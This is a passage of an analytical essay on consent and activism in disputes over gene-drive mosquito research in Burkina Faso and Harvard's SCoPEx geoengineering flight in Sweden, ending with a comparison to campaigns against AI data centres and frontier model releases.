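- Measures are in place to avoid or limit harm, "as appropriate".
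- "Where appropriate", somebody has "sought or obtained" the consent, or the approval and involvement, of Indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect, in line with national circumstances and law.

Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reported that the UN had "put the brakes on gene drives", and GMWatch said that governments "must" now seek the approval of affected communities. The UN text is weaker, because a government can decide that consent isn't appropriate or that its own law doesn't require it. The words "sought or obtained" would also let a government ask for consent and then ignore the answer. Intellectual Property Watch (2018), which had no stake in the dispute, reported both the consent wording and the absence of a moratorium.

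The clause was still useful to campaigners because people without the expertise to argue with a geneticist about food webs could ask whether those living near a release had agreed to it. The idea also spread to other bodies. The IUCN, a conservation union whose members include governments and environmental groups, has a separate section on consent in its synthetic biology policy (IUCN, 2025).

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

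The first dispute about consent concerned villages in western Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a research consortium that the Gates Foundation supports, had worked there since 2012 with a Burkinabè research institute. In 2018 GMWatch wrote that, despite the project's claims, villagers had neither been consulted nor given their consent.

The team made its first release in July 2019, of about 5,000 sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. Reuters' *Scientists release sterile mosquitoes in Burkina to fight malaria* quoted Ali Tapsoba, an activist, who said Burkina Faso would not let its people "be used as guinea pigs" and warned that harm to one link in the food chain would spread to the next. Activists also pointed to genetically modified cotton, which the country had tried and then abandoned after farmers complained about its quality. The article also quoted the village chief,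 Pascal Traore, who said everyone there believed the project could reduce the malaria "that kills our sons and daughters".

Tapsoba's argument is a good example of what Snow and Benford call resonance, because a farmer who has never heard of a gene drive may well remember the cotton. The argument also makes Tapsoba hard to dismiss as a mouthpiece for foreigners, since a European campaigner is unlikely to have thought of it first.

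Tapsoba now speaks for a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology and, like ETC Group, he wants a moratorium. Foreign groups also cited the villages during the UN talks, so there is a clear connection between the local and foreign campaigns. It is unclear who approached whom, or whether any foreign organisation paid for the local campaign.

The researchers' case starts with malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Abdoulaye Diabaté, who leads the Burkinabè team, grew up in a village where malaria returned every rainy season. He says in The Conversation's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa* that he survived the disease at age three, but two of his cousins died of it. Responding to the concern about food webs, his colleague Federica Bernardini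 of Imperial College told News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* that environmental studies suggest no food chain depends on these mosquitoes, and that other species may fill their place. Opponents would say this evidence is too tentative for a technology designed to spread by itself.

The events of 2025 took six weeks:

1. On 11 July the national biosafety agency authorised a second small release. The environmental agency followed on 15 July, and an ethics committee also approved.
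2. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males at Souroukoudingan, according to Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. They carried no gene drive, but nearly all their offspring would be male, and male mosquitoes don't bite.
3. On 18 August the authorities told the team to stop all its work, and sealed the buildings that held its mosquitoes.
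4. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project.

Target Malaria gives most of these dates in its own account and says the villages had also agreed. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) describes how the authorities ordered the remaining samples destroyed and used insecticide on the males the team had already released.

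The government cited biosafety risks, the project's limited impact and scientific sovereignty. The second reason is odd, because the team released the mosquitoes to gather data and never expected the release to reduce malaria. The ministry supervises the biosafety agency that had issued the permit, and it is unclear what the ministry learned about the mosquitoes in those six weeks.

Kupferschmidt attributes the raid on the laboratory to a disinformation campaign. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the opponents' case was sound, because a project can face both false stories and honest objections. Tapsoba's worry about unpredictable effects on the environment is a judgement about uncertainty that nobody can simply fact-check. His coalition had publicly criticised the August release, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, but that does not connect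 it to the false stories. Some of the confusion came from the press. In 2019 Reuters wrongly said that a gene drive had made the males sterile, and anyone who believed that would have thought gene-drive mosquitoes were already loose in Souroukoudingan, although nobody has yet released one anywhere.

The evidence that international NGOs brought about the halt is weak. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* links the halt to the military government's increasingly hard line on organisations with foreign backing. The government therefore had its own reasons to distrust a project funded by an American billionaire's foundation, and it may have distrusted ETC Group for similar reasons. The campaign may have supplied arguments and kept the subject controversial. But the boomerang pattern involves outsiders putting pressure on a reluctant government,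 and this government seems to have needed little persuasion.

The work continued in other countries. Scientists in Uganda had to change their plans, but by 2026 a Ugandan institute was studying the same kind of male-producing mosquito in its laboratory. Target Malaria hopes to run gene-drive field trials in an African country by 2030.

### SCoPEx and the flight from Kiruna

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which David Keith and Frank Keutsch started, would have released a small amount of material from a balloon about 20 km up and measured how it behaved.

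According to the Keutsch Group, the flight planned for June 2021 would have tested the balloon's winch, propellers, navigation and communications before any experiment. It would have released nothing. The launch site was Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna, in Swedish Lapland, run by the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. The researchers say they chose it because an American balloon company had cancelled their agreement and no other American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer. Sweden also had favourable winds and "extremely low population areas" to land in.

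Those areas are in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia, many of whom herd reindeer. Herders need open land, which an engineer may regard as empty because few people live there.

The opponents explain the move to Sweden differently. Tom Goldtooth, director of the US-based Indigenous Environmental Network, says he had earlier alerted the Yaqui tribe to a planned flight near Tucson, Arizona, and that the tribe's spiritual leaders were appalled. The Saami Council's *Petition* says Indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped the project there. The Yaqui may well have objected, but the researchers' explanation is more specific, and they say they reported the cancelled agreement on their website at the time.

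On 8 February 2021 eleven organisations wrote to three Swedish ministers. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021) lists Greenpeace Sweden, ETC Group and Goldtooth's network among the signatories, but no Saami organisation. The signatories nevertheless complained that nobody seemed to have made a sincere effort to obtain Indigenous consent.

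The Saami Council, an association of Saami organisations in four countries, had never worked on geoengineering. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen 2023) reconstructs what happened from the letters and a later webinar. In February, ETC Group and Goldtooth, who also sits on its board, told the council about the flight. On 24 February, the council and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee, which Harvard had set up in 2019.

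They demanded that the flight be cancelled. They argued mainly that the technology could cause a disaster, for example if spraying stopped suddenly and temperatures jumped, that the prospect of it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions, and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. The council also objected that almost everyone on the advisory committee was American or lived in the United States. The Arctic Institute adds that old disputes between the Saami and the Swedish state over land made the failure to consult especially sensitive.

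Several bodies could stop the project the campaigners opposed. While the committee was still considering the flight, the Swedish Space Corporation said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* that it would not go ahead without the committee's approval. On 31 March the committee recommended that the researchers first hold discussions with the public in Sweden, and the company called off the flight the same day.

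The company said it cancelled the flight because scientists were divided, as quoted in AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Goering (2021) reported that it had acted under pressure from Indigenous people and environmental groups. The order of events supports her account, as does the committee's recommendation, which mentioned the project's implications for the Saami. This is some of the best evidence that any campaign covered here had influence, because the body that had to approve the flight changed the plan about five weeks after receiving the letter and referred to the people who had sent it.

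### A small test with a large purpose

Both campaigns opposed a test that was unlikely to hurt anyone, because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive and the balloon carried no particles. The Saami Council concedes that even the later experiment might have had little or no effect on its surroundings, but says it opposed these tests because it saw them as a first step towards making the technology legitimate.

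Before the dispute began, a comment letter posted by Legal Planet (2020), an environmental-law website, recommended that the committee consider only the experiment and that a separate body with a proper mandate consider society's wider concerns about solar geoengineering. This division is sensible in principle, but no such body was ready to hear the Saami. If the committee had considered only whether the balloon was safe, the Saami would have had nowhere to object to its purpose.

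SCoPEx never flew. Its advisory committee had planned to listen to Swedish and Indigenous people before making a final recommendation, according to The Harvard Crimson, but it is unclear whether it did. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Harvard's Shaw and Stock, says the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended the work, while the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) puts this in "late 2023". Both sources announced the end of the project on 18 March 2024.

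ETC Group (2024) called the end of the project a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Keutsch explained it differently in an email to the news service E&E, which Scientific American quoted. He said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", though he also mentioned lessons about governance and engagement. Keith had left for the University of Chicago the year before, but Harvard still studies solar geoengineering. The campaign clearly stopped the flight, but the project lasted three more years, so the campaign was probably only one of several reasons it ended.

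Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who once helped run Harvard's programme, thinks such victories can backfire. He told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that when responsible researchers stop, they leave room for "irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* also notes that visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar work advances less visibly. SCoPEx was easier to stop because it had published its plans and accepted a committee that could delay it. Other researchers could conclude that they should tell fewer people. Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, disagrees with people on both sides who think the case proved that oversight of small experiments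 can't work. She served on the committee, so she has inside knowledge but also a reason to defend it.

### Who spoke for whom

International groups clearly chose whom to tell about the Harvard flight. They also complained about the lack of Indigenous consent in Sweden before any Saami organisation took a public position. Oksanen finds close similarities between the groups' letter and the Saami Council's. The council could easily have been adopting other people's opinions.

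The Saami Council seems to have made up its own mind about SCoPEx, although foreign groups influenced when it heard about the experiment and from whom. It had helped to build the first global organisation of Indigenous peoples, whose second conference met in Kiruna in 1977, and Saami herders have clashed with environmentalists over wind farms and the protection of wolves, so it was unlikely to simply follow foreign campaigners. Its vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said the council had reacted "quite instinctively" because the idea went against its view of nature. The council then took the lead and got more than 30 Indigenous organisations to sign a letter asking Harvard to drop the project. The researchers could have contacted the council before the foreign groups did, but Oksanen found no sign that anyone who supported the experiment had tried.

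The council still isn't the same as the people who live around Kiruna, and some herders may not have objected to a balloon. Swedish Saami elect their own parliament, which did not sign the February letter.

The international groups might have objected even if the Saami had agreed to the flight. Hands Off Mother Earth, the campaign to which ETC Group and Goldtooth's network belong, welcomed the flight's cancellation in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (2021). The campaign said that the project violated the Saami right to consent, but also that "there is no form of engagement or consultation that could give legitimate consent". If that is true, asking the Saami first would have made no difference. The campaign's manifesto also opposes cloud brightening, even though researchers at the Great Barrier Reef got the local Indigenous organisation's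 agreement before testing a method of it, and one of the organisation's members observed the test.

When a community is divided, researchers can be just as selective about whom they quote. An experiment that added iron to the sea off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, had the approval of one of the islands' two Haida band councils, but many Haida rejected it.

Target Malaria relies on the agreement of villages in Burkina Faso, but campaigners said in 2018 that nobody had asked the villagers. Both could be true, because the project had seven more years to ask. An outsider would need to know who in each village took part, what the researchers told them and whether anyone could safely refuse. The opinion of a chief or an activist doesn't settle those questions.

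Even if the villagers agreed to the work, as the project says, they had no way to keep it going when the ministry ended it. Requiring consent gave opponents more leverage than it gave supporters, because one refusal could stop a test, while a village's agreement only allowed it to go on to the next authority.

Mosquitoes would carry a working gene drive far beyond the village that approved it, so the "potentially affected" communities in the 2018 decision might include much of West Africa. One village could hardly consent for all of them, but it's also hard to see why it should be able to deny them protection from malaria. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease-control agency, wants each country to assess the evidence, own the data and make the final decision. A national government has wider responsibilities than a village, but as Burkina Faso showed, it may not ask its people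 either.

Governments returned to the subject in July 2026, at a meeting of the convention's scientific advisory body. IIFB (2026), the forum through which Indigenous organisations take part in the convention, asked for consent and precaution, and for experts to consider the cultural effects of engineered organisms. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, in its *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), asked for help for countries that choose to research and use the technology. These positions can be compatible if a community is free to consent to the technology.

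### What AI campaigners could refuse

Both campaigns had a physical site, a community that outsiders could identify, and someone who could refuse permission. Campaigns against an AI data centre also have all three, but campaigns against the release of an AI model mostly lack them.

| Case | Site | Community | Who could refuse | What a refusal stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified mosquitoes | Souroukoudingan | The villagers and their neighbours | The village, the regulators or the government | Releases in that country |
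| SCoPEx flight | Esrange, near Kiruna | The Saami | The committee, the launch company or the Swedish government | The flight, unless another site is available |
| AI data centre | A plot of land with a large power supply | People living nearby | Local or national authorities | One building |
| Release of a frontier model | None outside the company's own network | Potentially everyone | Mainly the government of the company's home country | Release, and possibly further development |

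Data centres are usually easier to relocate than test sites, which weakens the comparison. SCoPEx needed low winds, dry land to come down on and a crew that could launch a heavy balloon, and few places offered all of these in the summer of 2021. A company that loses one site for a data centre can usually look for another, though the largest centres need so much electricity that the choice is narrower than it seems. Geoengineers also have alternatives, and Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, suggests the far south as technically harder but politically simpler. Smith also thinks that government-backed experiments would be hard to deter, which is discouraging for AI campaigners because the US and Chinese governments both want their own companies to succeed.

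The neighbours' complaints don't match the danger either. People near a data centre worry about noise, water and electricity bills, as many American opponents do, and a company could fix all of these and still train the same model. The Saami Council, by contrast, accepted that the flight itself might be harmless and opposed it because of what it might lead to. A town could refuse a data centre for a similar reason, but planning authorities mostly judge how a building will affect the area, and a court might not let them consider what its computers will do.

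A more basic difference is that AI development doesn't require an outdoor test. The mosquito researchers had to test their insects in a real village to learn how they behaved there, and they needed permits to do so. An AI company can do most of its testing on computers it already owns or rents, then offer the model in dozens of countries on the same day. A clinic in Rwanda can protect its patients from the model's mistakes by declining to use it, but that wouldn't affect how the company trains the next one.

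Governments could create such a stage by requiring permission before a company trains or releases a frontier model. PauseAI's German chapter wants a licensing authority that would do this. Campaigners in Sweden found a committee and a state-owned company that could already say no, whereas AI campaigners would first have to persuade governments to create a body with that power. They would also have to decide whose consent it should seek. The nearest thing AI campaigns have to the consent clause of 2018 is the Superintelligence Statement's call for "strong public buy-in", which does not specify whose consent is needed.
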